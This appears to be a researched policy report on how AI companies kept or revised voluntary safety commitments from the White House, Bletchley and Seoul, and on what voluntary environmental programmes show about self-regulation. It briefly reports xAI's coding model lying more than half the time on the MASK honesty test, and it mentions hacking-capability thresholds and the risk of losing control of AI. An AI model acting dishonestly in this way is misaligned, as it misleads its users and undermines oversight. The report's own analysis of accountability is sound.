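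Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, told Transformer in 2024 that most companies were technically keeping most of the promises, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta had bounty programmes that excluded jailbreaks, and Transformer reported that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for its bounties because it had expanded the programme to include model issues. The programme may have changed between the two assessments, or one of them may be wrong. OpenAI's sole first place depended on this judgement, because losing that single point would have left it tied with Anthropic.

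The same article cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into a week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI nevertheless scored 100% for red-teaming. The researchers had excluded press reports and were judging a later model, o1, for which OpenAI had published detailed test results. They applied their rules correctly, but a customer who sees the score is unlikely to realize that OpenAI reportedly rushed the tests of an earlier model.

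The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but a company that wants to sell a model would do that anyway. The search for evidence went back to the beginning of 2023, several months before any company signed, so a company could earn points for things it had already done.

NVIDIA, for example, earned its point for external red-teaming by taking part in the DEF CON test. It had agreed to the test four months before it signed the White House commitments, so the commitments can't have caused it to take part. The point also didn't depend on what NVIDIA did with the findings. All seven signatories that had supplied models to DEF CON earned this point, and the only other company to earn it was Scale AI. Some of these companies had further evidence, such as OpenAI, which had recruited a standing network of outside experts.

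To measure the effect of the promises, researchers would need to know how the companies would have scored in early 2023. If a company had 14 points before it signed and 15 afterwards, the promise could account for at most a small part of its score. Scoring companies that never signed, such as xAI and Mistral, would also help. If they improved just as much over the same period, the signers' improvement probably came from competition, customers or fashion.

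### What companies answered when asked

A year after the first signing, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each promise, and every company except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, outside reporting and public reporting. *Tech companies nowhere near developing safe and trustworthy AI*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, quotes Merve Hickok, a lecturer there, who saw "some good practices" in how companies treated their own products but thought they were far from good governance.

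Wang and colleagues note that their findings largely match the magazine's. The agreement is reassuring about their scoring but isn't really independent confirmation, because both reviews relied on what the companies chose to disclose. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital-rights group, complained to Transformer that even when companies said they had done comprehensive red-teaming, outsiders didn't know the results or exactly what the companies had tested for.

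In December 2024, the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to companies about their White House promises and about the AI Elections Accord, which 27 companies had signed in Munich that February. The accord contained eight commitments to combat deceptive election material such as deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images of people). The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rates only the election promises, but the companies' replies about both sets of promises are public.

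The accord's signatories had three opportunities to report their progress. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May 2024, and about 85% gave him some information. The accord's website invited updates that September, and fewer than half sent one. The Brennan Center made its request in December, and only 12 replied. Across the three opportunities, companies addressed about two-thirds of their commitments on average.

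Companies responded better to the senator, perhaps because a senator can summon executives to a hearing or propose a law, while a policy institute can only publish a report. The senator's letter also came first, so some companies may have felt in December that they had already answered. Still, the difference is some evidence that a person with power can get answers about even a voluntary promise.

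The Brennan Center's ratings have the same weakness as Wang and colleagues' zeros. *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains in its appendix that the center accepted the companies' claims without checking them, and that 65.5% of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had submitted no report. Some of those companies may have done good work without reporting it. The center concluded that, without compulsory reporting, many signatories had enjoyed the goodwill from signing without having to account for what they did afterward.

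When the Brennan Center asked companies for specific actions under each numbered White House promise, some interpreted the request loosely. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, described the company's work in general terms. Google's reply, in the same collection, went through the promises in order and included some concrete examples, such as improvements to its watermarking tool. But Google also cited two newer promises as evidence that it had kept two of the older ones. It listed the safety commitments it signed at the 2024 Seoul summit under sharing information about risks, and the Munich election accord under watermarking.

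### After the change of administration

The companies said they intended their promises to remain in effect until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. President Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order did not cancel those promises, but it was much less clear whether anyone in the government still cared about them.

Shortly before Trump took office, only some of the 16 signatories explicitly said they would keep the promises, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. In Amazon's reply to the Brennan Center on 28 January, eight days after the inauguration, Schrantz wrote that the company continued to invest in safety and security "in line with those commitments". This is a fairly clear statement of support, but it describes what Amazon was doing then and does not promise to continue.

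In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its website. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, responded that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The removal made the commitments harder for customers to find, though it didn't cancel them, and the government has archived them. Clark gave his assurance only after the Midas Project had noticed the change.

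Anthropic's page *Voluntary Commitments* links its practices to its pledges, including those it made at Seoul and under a code of conduct from the G7 group of wealthy democracies. Wang and colleagues praise the page as an example to other companies, but add that it shows only how Anthropic sees its own compliance. The page at least gives critics specific claims to examine. Companies that said nothing in 2025 can later claim either that they always stood by the promises or that the promises had lapsed.

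The evidence behind the scores ends three weeks before the inauguration, so they don't cover what happened afterwards. Some of the promised conduct certainly continued under the new president. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were still giving government institutes access to their systems and fixing some of the flaws those institutes found. But they did so under separate agreements, so their cooperation doesn't show that the 2023 promises were the reason.

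### Does scoring companies change what they do?

With no official monitor, public scores might put some pressure on companies. A company that ranks near the bottom may improve to avoid embarrassment. There is little evidence on whether this works.

One of the longest-running attempts is the Ranking Digital Rights index, which has scored technology and telecommunications companies on privacy and freedom of expression since 2015. Kogen's *From Statistics to Stories* (2024) draws on an evaluation of the 2018 index that Kogen was hired to do, interviewing 14 civil-society organisations about how they used the scores. In *Using Data to Support Social Movements* (2022), a summary for Ranking Digital Rights, Kogen explains that the index gave campaigners information that journalists would trust and want to publish, and that could support many different stories. One campaigner suggested using a falling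 score to show that a company had grown closer to an authoritarian government.

Many of the organisations had trouble using the index. Each edition contained tens of thousands of data points, and small groups with overworked staff did not know where to begin. They wanted somebody to pick out the parts relevant to their campaigns.

A score can change a company's conduct in this way only if a campaigner finds something useful in it, a journalist publishes the story, and the company cares enough to respond. Kogen's research mainly covers the first two steps. It supports the idea that scores can help campaigners, but it does not measure whether companies treated their users better as a result.

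The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose creators include two of Wang's co-authors, rates AI developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that it then fell to about 41 in 2025, erasing most of the improvement that public scoring had seemed to produce.

These averages are a rough guide, because the index's questions and the companies it covers have changed. Adding harder questions or less open companies could lower the average without any company becoming more secretive. Some of the earlier rise may also not have reflected greater openness. It is safer to follow individual companies. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, went from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, a large improvement even allowing for changes in the questions.

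Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and worked with the index's researchers scored considerably higher than the rest. Contact with the researchers may have led companies to disclose more, or companies that were already open may have been more willing to cooperate. A company can also raise its score by disclosing what it already does. Outsiders then learn something new, but the models may be no safer than before.

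The largest companies seem to have responded only partly. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle of the 2025 index. The index's researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad score but see little reason to earn an outstanding one, so the incentive to disclose in Grossman and Milgrom's theory seems weak here. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, such as IBM, were more open, perhaps because business customers ask harder questions before they buy.

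The same five companies had been among the top six for the White House promises, so a company's rank depends heavily on what the index measures. Scoring the 16 signatories again on the same 30 questions would be more informative, because it would show which companies had changed. Wang and colleagues have published their search scripts and the evidence for every score, so another team could do this without any company's permission.

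## What happened to the promises made at the AI summits?

Britain hosted the first of a series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and later summits took place in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Two of the promises made at these summits are specific enough to check against what happened later. At Bletchley, governments and companies reached an understanding about testing new models before release. In Seoul, companies promised to publish the rules they would follow to handle severe risks.

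### The testing understanding at Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that governments and leading AI companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the official text, was vaguer. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and acknowledged that testing should happen both before and after release, but no company agreed to hand over a model.

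Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* notes that Politico reported in late April 2024 that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, but three had not yet done so. The Center for AI Safety named the three as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Only Google DeepMind had given UK AISI early access.

It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke a promise or Sunak announced one they never made. They may have agreed to more in private than appears in the statement. Under the statement, each government has a role in testing models "developed within their countries", which for these three companies mostly meant the United States. Google DeepMind, the only company that gave access, has its headquarters in London, so Britain had the strongest claim to test its models.

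Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, given the problems with access. The ministry pointed to the new promises made at Seoul, replying that "the agreements reached in Seoul today speak for themselves".

Access did improve, and by 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were letting UK AISI test their safeguards. But Google, the most cooperative company in 2024, gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 only after releasing it to the public. In 2026 OpenAI provided GPT-6 Astra before release, while Anthropic reportedly kept a later Claude model out of the institute's pre-release tests. Each company still decides whether to grant access to each model, and the Bletchley statement doesn't require it to explain a refusal.

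### What sixteen companies signed in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 were much more precise. The sixteen original signatories included companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as well as the large American developers. Each promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies also promised to:

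- set thresholds at which a risk would be "deemed intolerable", and explain how they had chosen them;
- describe what they would do if a model reached a threshold, and in the extreme "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all";
- tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit;
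- explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments took part in assessing the risks.

The companies "are accountable" for developing AI safely, according to one of the text's three headings. But the only duty under that heading is to keep the other promises, including by setting up *internal* accountability arrangements and assigning staff and resources. In Bovens's terms, the companies had accepted a duty to explain themselves, but no outside body had the job of questioning or judging them.

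The commitments also contain two loopholes. The first is that they apply only to "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company with weaker models could argue that it had nothing to report. The second, which later became important, is that a company's approach "may evolve", provided that the company publishes the changes and its reasons.

### Who published a framework?

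METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of the frameworks. Twenty companies have now signed, because four joined after the summit, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains. The British government added new signatories to its page on the commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published a framework, six that have not, and two that have published something else. Two of the twelve (Magic and NVIDIA) and two of the six (01.AI and Minimax) were late joiners. The original sixteen signatories did as follows:

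| Outcome | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published by the deadline | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Published, apparently by the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Naver |
| Published a draft in February 2025 and a full version in August | xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Published nothing | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

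The Midas Project, the watchdog group that noticed Anthropic's missing web page, was harsher. In a press release nine days after the deadline, it said that ten of the sixteen companies had failed to fulfil every part of the commitment (Midas Project, 2025). Its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies received an F.

The two trackers disagree mainly because they measure different things. METR records whether a document exists and explicitly does not endorse its contents, whereas the Midas Project graded the documents against each part of the promise. Meta published on time but still fell short of that standard. The Midas Project's verdict also describes February 2025, while METR's list includes documents published later. It is therefore accurate to say that twelve companies published, that ten of the original sixteen did, or that only six of those sixteen had done everything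 they promised by mid-February 2025.

The publication dates also help show whether the promise changed anything. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, before anyone signed in Seoul, so the summit can't have caused either. But Meta published on 3 February 2025 and Microsoft on 8 February, according to a copy of METR's list in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. Both published in the last week before the deadline, which is fairly good evidence that it mattered to them.

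### How good are the frameworks?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, compared the twelve frameworks with established practice in dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, giving more credit for firm words such as "we will" than for "we may consider". One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency. The team published the reasons for all 780 scores.

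Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The overall score is the average of four parts, which count equally:

| Part of the framework | Median | Best company | Combined best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
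| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The last column shows the scores of an imaginary company that copied the best existing passage on every criterion. Its overall score would be 54%, three times the median. At least one company had already written each of those passages, which is evidence that the researchers weren't demanding the impossible. The column also suggests that governance would be the easiest part to improve. Companies can borrow risk committees and internal auditors from banking, but nobody yet has a mature method for measuring the risk that people will lose control of an AI system.

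The low percentages don't prove that companies broke the Seoul commitments, because the researchers deliberately chose a stricter standard. But the two standards are similar on one point. Under the Seoul commitments, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept in terms that an outsider could verify. Most used words such as "severe" without defining them. Companies could reply that the commitments also allow thresholds based on a model's capabilities, which several frameworks describe more clearly. Even so, an outsider would struggle to tell when most of these companies had reached a point at which they had promised to stop.

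The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. A larger limitation is that their scores, like those for the White House promises, are based on what companies publish rather than what they do.

Rankings change when assessors include conduct. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action against AI risks, grades companies more broadly in its *AI Safety Index* (2025). It gave Google DeepMind a C+ for its safety framework and Meta a D+, although Meta had narrowly beaten Google in SaferAI's scores. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign in Seoul, each got an F. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which signed but had published no framework by METR's count, got a D-. Signing seems to go with slightly better grades, though companies that already cared about safety were probably more willing to sign.

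### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and offered it to all its free users within days. It published no account of its safety tests at the time. A spokesperson told reporters on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said the company considered the release "experimental" and would publish a report when the model was ready for full production.

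According to TIME, a short report appeared 22 days after the release, and a 17-page report followed on 28 April. The longer report mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them or indicate whether UK AISI was among them.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". Their open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI UK (2025), relied particularly on the duty to explain how outsiders take part in testing. It asked Google to publish future reports on a fixed timetable and to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that UK AISI and other outside testers had examined the model (Nolan, 2025). Google also named three of the other testers to TIME, and acknowledged that UK AISI had received the model only after release.

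The Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing reports, which weakens the complaint about lateness. Google was not unusual either, since OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool that February. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group had chosen Google partly because DeepMind was nearby.

The complaint about outside testers is stronger. The commitment allowed Google to have no outside testers, but required it to say so. In April, Google did not answer direct questions about whether it had given the model to the British or American institute. It answered the question about the British one only in August, when the model had been in public use for five months.

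This dispute came closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than any other over the summit promises. Public figures put questions to a named company, judged its conduct and obtained some of the missing facts. But they signed as individuals and couldn't summon anyone or impose a penalty, and Google's statement to the press did not offer the timetable they had requested. According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the campaigners wanted to hold Google accountable partly to "maintain the legitimacy" of the summits. They evidently thought that unpunished breaches would eventually damage the summits' reputation.

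### xAI's missed deadlines

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. It then set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version and missed that too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, although it had promised in Seoul to disclose what its models could do (Fortune (2025) drew attention to the contrast). The full framework arrived in August.

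Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's delayed final document was weaker than its draft. In the draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but in the final version it said only that it "may" give outside experts unredacted versions of its publications. The final version also left out the draft's specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released between the two versions, exceeded the draft's limits on hacking ability.

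The final framework did contain one clear rule, that xAI would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher of the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts for its user. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

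The precise promise was valuable because outsiders could compare 71.9% with 50% and ask xAI for an explanation. They could not have done so if the framework had merely ruled out "unacceptable" dishonesty, which is also why a company might prefer vague promises.

### Anthropic removes its promise to pause

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had served as a template for the others. It set out levels of capability and the safeguards required at each. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

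Changes to the policy had already caused one argument. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic might have abandoned one of its early commitments. The outlet later clarified that Anthropic had discussed the change, but in a marked-up PDF rather than on the web page listing the policy's versions.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of its scaling policy, this time very publicly. It dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.0 (2026) instead has a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with provisions for outside review, recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix on commitments relating to competitors.

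Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one developer achieves little if the others carry on. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, also said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher, because admitting to a dangerous capability could have forced a ruinous delay. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

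That second argument is a serious one. If a strict rule tempts a company to misjudge its own models, the public may be better off with a looser rule and honest test results. But the temptation arises because Anthropic judges its own models and also bears the consequences. Having someone else judge them would also have removed the temptation, while keeping the pause.

In July 2026, seven outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Mistral, which received a failing grade in the institute's index, objected that the index penalises companies that release their model weights and let customers build in their own safeguards. This may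 be a fair criticism of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral never published the framework it had promised in Seoul, since Meta had also released open-weight models and still published one.

### Can a company break a promise that it may rewrite?

Anthropic's defenders say it broke no promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the new version, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Stelling and colleagues quote this warning from the previous version, which said Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if competitors lacked them. A critic quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that a company that breaks a promise should still answer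 for it.

A company that is free to rewrite its framework still breaks it by acting against the text before changing it. xAI did this when it released Grok Code Fast 1, unless one accepts the company's exception for coding models.

A company can also break the Seoul commitments by changing its framework without publishing its reasons. In September 2025 Google changed a statement that it "will" update its safety analysis to say that it "may", and removed the names of the internal councils responsible. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes or for xAI's. They contrast both with Anthropic's revision, which came with a long public explanation. On this reading, Anthropic made the most dramatic change but followed the agreed procedure better than Google, whose changes were smaller.

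It is less clear whether Anthropic kept the substance of the Seoul commitments. It had promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, and the text makes no exception for competitors' actions. But the clause that lets approaches evolve refers to all eight numbered paragraphs, including the one with this promise. A lawyer could argue either side, and there is no court or committee to settle the matter.

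The same problem arises when a company interprets its framework without changing it. In February 2026 OpenAI classified its GPT-5.3-Codex model as highly capable at hacking. Critics said this should have triggered safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Gallagher notes that no independent body could decide before the release who was right.

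So a company can break a promise it is free to rewrite, but outsiders can rely on that promise only until the next revision. Anthropic revised its policy four more times between April and July 2026, according to the change log in the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A company has the strongest reason to rewrite a promise to pause when pausing would be expensive, which is also when the promise is most valuable.

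### New Delhi and the missing follow-up

Anthropic dropped its pause in the week after the fourth summit, in New Delhi. Companies at the summit made new voluntary promises to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to improve tests of how well models work in different languages and cultures. The second promise continues the kind of work Singapore began with its red-teaming challenge. Neither promise covered reporting on the Seoul frameworks, so companies that had missed the 2025 deadline did not face a new one.

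The Bletchley understanding fails all five tests, since it did not require anyone to publish a list of the models that governments had tested. The Seoul commitments partly pass on publication, because ten of the sixteen original signatories produced a framework, and they pass on attribution, because each framework carries its company's name. Their record on remediation is mixed. Google eventually produced a proper safety report, but Google and xAI both weakened their frameworks when they revised them.

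The promises also pass the test of being tracked, though non-profit groups did most of the tracking. UK AISI described what the frameworks had in common but did not score them. No company is known to have faced a penalty from either host government for publishing late or not at all. The consequences were bad grades, critical articles and one angry letter, until California and the European Union made safety frameworks a legal requirement.

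## When have voluntary programmes in other industries changed behaviour?

Twenty AI companies have signed the Seoul promises, and most of the largest had already signed similar ones at the White House. With so few companies, and no scores from before they signed, nobody can say with much confidence what signing changed. Voluntary environmental programmes provide better evidence. American trade associations and government agencies have run them for factories and power stations since the late 1980s, and researchers had pollution data both for the many companies that joined and for competitors that did not.

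### What would they have done anyway?

Suppose the members of a voluntary programme cut their pollution by 30% in five years. If companies outside the programme also cut theirs by 30%, perhaps because cleaner equipment had become cheaper, the programme may have achieved nothing. Evaluators have to compare what the members did with what they would have done without joining, which nobody can observe.

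Simply comparing members with non-members can make a programme look better or worse than it is, because companies choose whether to join. A company that has already ordered new filters loses nothing by joining, and the programme then gets credit for the filters. A company with a bad record may join to hide among better ones. It might then improve quickly because it hasn't yet made the cheap and easy changes, or slowly because its plants are old and hard to clean up.

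### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices, and required all its members to adopt it.

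The code specified what companies had to do but not how much they had to achieve. A company could meet the requirement for continuing waste reduction by using less paper in its offices. Each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

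King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this was enough. They followed about 1,500 companies with 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, using a public register in which American factories must report toxic chemical releases. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then measured how far each plant's releases were above or below the level they calculated as normal for its size and type.

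Companies that were dirtier than expected for their size and type were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known companies, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. But that comparison could use only companies that changed status, and membership grew only from 130 to 160 during the study. The evidence that the programme slowed its members' improvement is therefore weak, but neither comparison showed that it helped them improve.

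Toxic releases from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the same decade. A member could truthfully have announced a large reduction since joining, and a reader could not have known that companies outside the programme were doing at least as well.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) deals more directly with the problem of who joins, using 3,278 plants and data up to 2001. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates the method with Dow Chemical. Dow might join because local regulators are putting pressure on a plant in New Jersey. Its Louisiana plant would then enter the programme too, even though that pressure doesn't directly affect pollution there. Plants that join because of events elsewhere show the effect of membership more clearly than plants whose own circumstances led the company to sign.

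They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership cancelled out three to four years of that decline. But the method assumes that staff at one plant don't teach staff at another how to cut pollution. If engineers in New Jersey taught their colleagues in Louisiana, the New Jersey regulators would have affected both plants, and the estimate would be unreliable.

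King and Lenox suggest that joining a safety programme could make a company dirtier because membership works partly as insurance. After an accident, a member can show that it followed accepted practice, and campaigners find it harder to pick out the bad companies when all members display the same code. A company that feels less pressure may make less effort. This explanation is reasonable, but neither study observed managers deciding to make less effort.

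The same programme seems to have done better on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that members' plants had fewer accidents. An explosion injures a company's own workers and stops its production, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. Companies may have adopted the parts of the code that were in their own interest and neglected the rest.

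### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Releases halved a year ahead of schedule. However, the EPA measured the cuts from 1988, so some of the reduction happened before any company had signed up.

Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial academic debate about whether voluntary pollution programmes work. Khanna and Damon's 1999 study of chemical companies found that joining the voluntary 33/50 programme led to a significant fall in toxic releases between 1991 and 1993, even after allowing for the kind of company that joined.

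In 2006 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran, who later co-wrote the Responsible Care study, pointed out that companies were already legally required to phase out two of the 17 chemicals because they damaged the ozone layer. Once she excluded those two and weighted the others by their danger to health, the programme no longer appeared to have reduced emissions in several important industries. Khanna and Damon had allowed for differences between companies, but cuts required by law could still have made the voluntary programme look effective.

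Anyone evaluating AI companies' promises could make the same mistake. California and the European Union now require safety frameworks by law, so a framework published this year is poor evidence that the Seoul commitments worked.

### Early and late joiners

Climate Challenge, a programme to reduce greenhouse gases from American power companies, resembles the AI promises more closely than Responsible Care does. The government and the industry negotiated it while the Clinton administration was considering limits on emissions. The Department of Energy told companies that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation". Each company set its own target and reported its progress every year. Companies could leave at any time, and the department did not penalise those that missed their targets.

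*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) compared 62 companies that signed a voluntary agreement at the opening ceremony in March 1995, 21 that signed later and 49 that never did. By 2000, the early joiners had cut their emissions per unit of electricity significantly more than the non-members, but the late joiners had not, and neither had members as a group.

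The study estimates the reduction at 14.1% for early joiners and 1.6% for all participants. The 14.1% figure is hard to interpret. In the worked example behind it, an early joiner's emissions fall by about 70%, from 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour in 1996 to 0.204 in 2000. Dividing that fall by five, presumably for the five years of data, gives 14.1%. A 70% cut in so short a time is hard to believe of companies that generated, on average, 78% of their electricity from fossil fuels, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

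The early joiners were under more pressure from the start. Politicians in their states were more likely to favour environmental laws, the companies spent more dealing with regulators, and customers were more likely to know their names. They had also invested more in pollution controls beforehand. The late joiners had invested less than even the companies that never joined.

Companies that joined late could also share the credit for what others had done. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that members had promised cuts equal to almost half of what the United States had pledged internationally. A company that joined after that could associate itself with this success with little effort, and its own inaction would hardly affect the total. Staying out could embarrass a company. A non-profit group listed Virginia Power among the country's worst polluters partly because it had not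 joined. Joining and doing nothing was less risky, because the public could see who had joined far more easily than it could compare members' emissions.

There is a similar gap among the companies that signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments. Those that signed in July 2023 later scored higher than those that signed in September. But the resemblance may be a coincidence, because the commitments suited the September group's businesses less well.

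Results for single programmes could be flukes, so Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine earlier American studies, covering more than 30,000 firms, in *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (2008). They found no persuasive evidence that participants improved more than non-participants, and programmes in which companies monitored themselves did particularly badly. Pooling can't correct mistakes in the original studies, and it averages very different programmes together, but a large general benefit would probably have shown up across nine studies.

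### How a threat produces a signature

Why do companies join programmes that ask them to spend money? The economists Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, explain it by the law that might follow if they refuse. In its simplest form, the argument needs only three numbers. A law would cost the company *L*, the legislature will pass it with probability *p* if the company refuses to cooperate, and the voluntary programme costs *C*. Refusing costs the company *p × L* on average, so it accepts the programme if

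*C ≤ p × L*

Suppose the law would cost the company 100. If the law has a 30% chance of passing, the company will accept a programme that costs up to 30, but if the chance is 5%, it will accept only one that costs up to 5. A government that wants steps costing 20 will get them in the first case. In the second, it must either ask for steps that cost no more than 5 or go without an agreement.

Whether the agreement is good for the public depends on what the company achieves with the 20. A company that is free to choose its own methods might achieve for 20 everything that a clumsy law would have made it do for 100. The public then gets the full benefit for certain instead of a 30% chance of it. But if the company does only a fifth as much, the public gets 20% of the benefit, less than the 30% it could have expected on average by waiting for the law.

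All this assumes that the company keeps its promise. Suppose instead that signing is free, that it makes the threat of a law go away, and that nobody checks what happens next. The company now has another option:

| Choice | Average cost with a 30% threat | Average cost with a 5% threat |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to sign | 30 | 5 |
| Sign and comply | 20 | 20 |
| Sign and do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The cheapest choice for a company in both columns is to sign and do nothing. The threat is strong enough to make the company sign, but it gives the company no reason to keep its commitments. Even a very weak threat can get many companies to sign, so a government can't judge a programme by how many join.

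Monitoring changes the bottom row. Suppose an outsider might catch the company doing nothing, and the 30% threat would then return. The company would expect doing nothing to cost it more than 20 only if it thought the chance of being caught was above two in three. With a 5% threat, even certain detection would cost it only 5, so it would still break the promise. Monitoring and the threat of a law therefore have to work together. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) analyses agreements that a government has obtained by threatening a law but can't fully enforce.

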